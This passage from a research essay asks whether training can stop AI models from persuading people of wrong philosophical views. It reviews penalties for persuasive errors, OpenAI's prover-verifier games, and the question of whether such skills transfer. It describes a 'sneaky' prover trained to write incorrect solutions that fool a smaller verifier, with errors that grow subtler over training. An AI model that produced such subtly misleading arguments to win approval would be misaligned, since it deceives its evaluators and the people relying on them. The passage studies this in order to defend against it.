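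The hope is that the habit would spread to questions without provable answers. Researchers have found that models trained to misbehave in one narrow way can start misbehaving in many others. Training models not to mislead people in one narrow setting might likewise make them less misleading in others.

There are three reasons for doubt. A model that can tell provable questions from open ones may be careful with the provable ones and as persuasive as ever with the open ones. It may also learn to write unconvincingly when that is rewarded, while remaining just as able to persuade. And the penalty doesn't help when the model believes its own bad argument, because it has no reason to hold back.

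The training could make the problem worse. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong. With a penalty of 1, its expected reward is 0.6a, so it gains by becoming more persuasive about everything. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* warns that training AI to be better at philosophy could make it better at persuading people of incorrect views. It is unclear whether this penalty would reduce that risk on balance, and a team that tried it would have to measure persuasiveness separately for right and wrong answers.

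### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI also used known answers to train against misleading arguments, but they trained the evaluator as well as the writer. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

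The prover had two roles. In its helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that did so. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover then trained in both roles against the new verifier.
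3. Its solutions went into the verifier's training material for the next round.

If the verifier's score was above average for the problem, the prover gained that amount when the solution matched its role and lost it when it didn't. The prover lost 1 point for any solution with a below-average score.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get correct answers. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before training. After the game, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions just as easily. It was still less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They think a second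 model that rewrites the first model's solutions for readers might avoid some of the loss.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. Its early solutions contained several obvious errors, while a later one might contain a single wrong translation of words into an equation. People also caught fewer of the later errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

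The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With equal computing power, the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have prevented these failures.

Another version of the experiment had no roles. The prover's only reward was the verifier's score, which made this training on approval. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The verifier then learned from the failures and became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds than in earlier ones. This last result also comes from the flawed pilot study.

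Prover-verifier training needs an answer key to label the verifier's examples and to check whether each solution fits the prover's role. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues used no answer key, but its critics learned to quibble. In philosophy, a prover-verifier game could use arguments about whether a conclusion follows from its premises or about what a theory recommends. A sneaky prover would be useful for the experiment above because its flaws would come from optimising against an evaluator, whereas an editor would have to invent them. But developers would be training a model to mislead, and the same model also plays the helpful role.

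### Whether the skill transfers

Anything learned from these questions, in testing or in training, helps with disputed philosophy only if it transfers. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not study whether legibility transfers to other subjects, though they expect that training on many subjects might help. More generally, Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill has transferred to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task.

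Bentham's Bulldog makes the optimistic case. People seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the visible universe. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which turned out to work on philosophical questions even though evolution didn't select for philosophical insight. Training AI on questions with known answers could likewise produce a general ability to reason that works on philosophical questions.

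He describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that relies on this. Developers would train several very capable AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple theories. Developers would see which AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

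He also acknowledges that the best way of reasoning about things that can be verified may not be the best way of reasoning about other things. Careful reasoning might only make a set of beliefs more coherent, in which case someone who starts from the wrong moral intuitions could stay wrong however well she reasons. The plan also gives no reason to prefer one of two AIs that score equally well on every verifiable question. An AI that trusts intuitions about cases and one that trusts simple theories might both forecast excellently and still disagree about creating happy people.

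The evidence so far is mixed. The models that do best on other benchmarks tend to judge philosophical critiques best, which suggests that general ability carries over. But extended reasoning, which has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming, barely helped them judge the critiques. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because developers train it mainly on subjects with easily checked answers. Calibration training on factual questions transferred only partly to other subjects. Models have become good writers, but Bowkis and colleagues don't count that as transfer from checkable tasks, because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly.

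Carlsmith's staged test, in which models train on easier problems and are tested on harder ones, could also show how quickly a remedy's effect shrinks as problems get harder. If a remedy reduces false acceptance by 20 points on plain logical errors and 5 on undisputed equivocations, its effect on disputed arguments could be a point or two, or none. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for research, in which models train on various substitute tasks and then attempt problems that people solved after the models' training data ended.

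Recently solved problems are better tests than planted flaws in one respect. A model might behave better on questions it can identify as having an answer, and every ordinary test question has one. A problem solved after the training data ended still appears open to the model, so its behaviour on that problem is better evidence of how it treats open questions. Philosophy produces few such problems, and each is useful only for models that weren't trained on its solution.

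Tests on disputed questions can show that training has failed to transfer. If a trained evaluator still accepts the happy-people argument when the nurse comes first and rejects it when the newborn does, the training hasn't removed the effect of order, whether or not the argument is sound. If her verdict stays the same, she may have learned to judge the argument well, or she may be making the same mistake both times.
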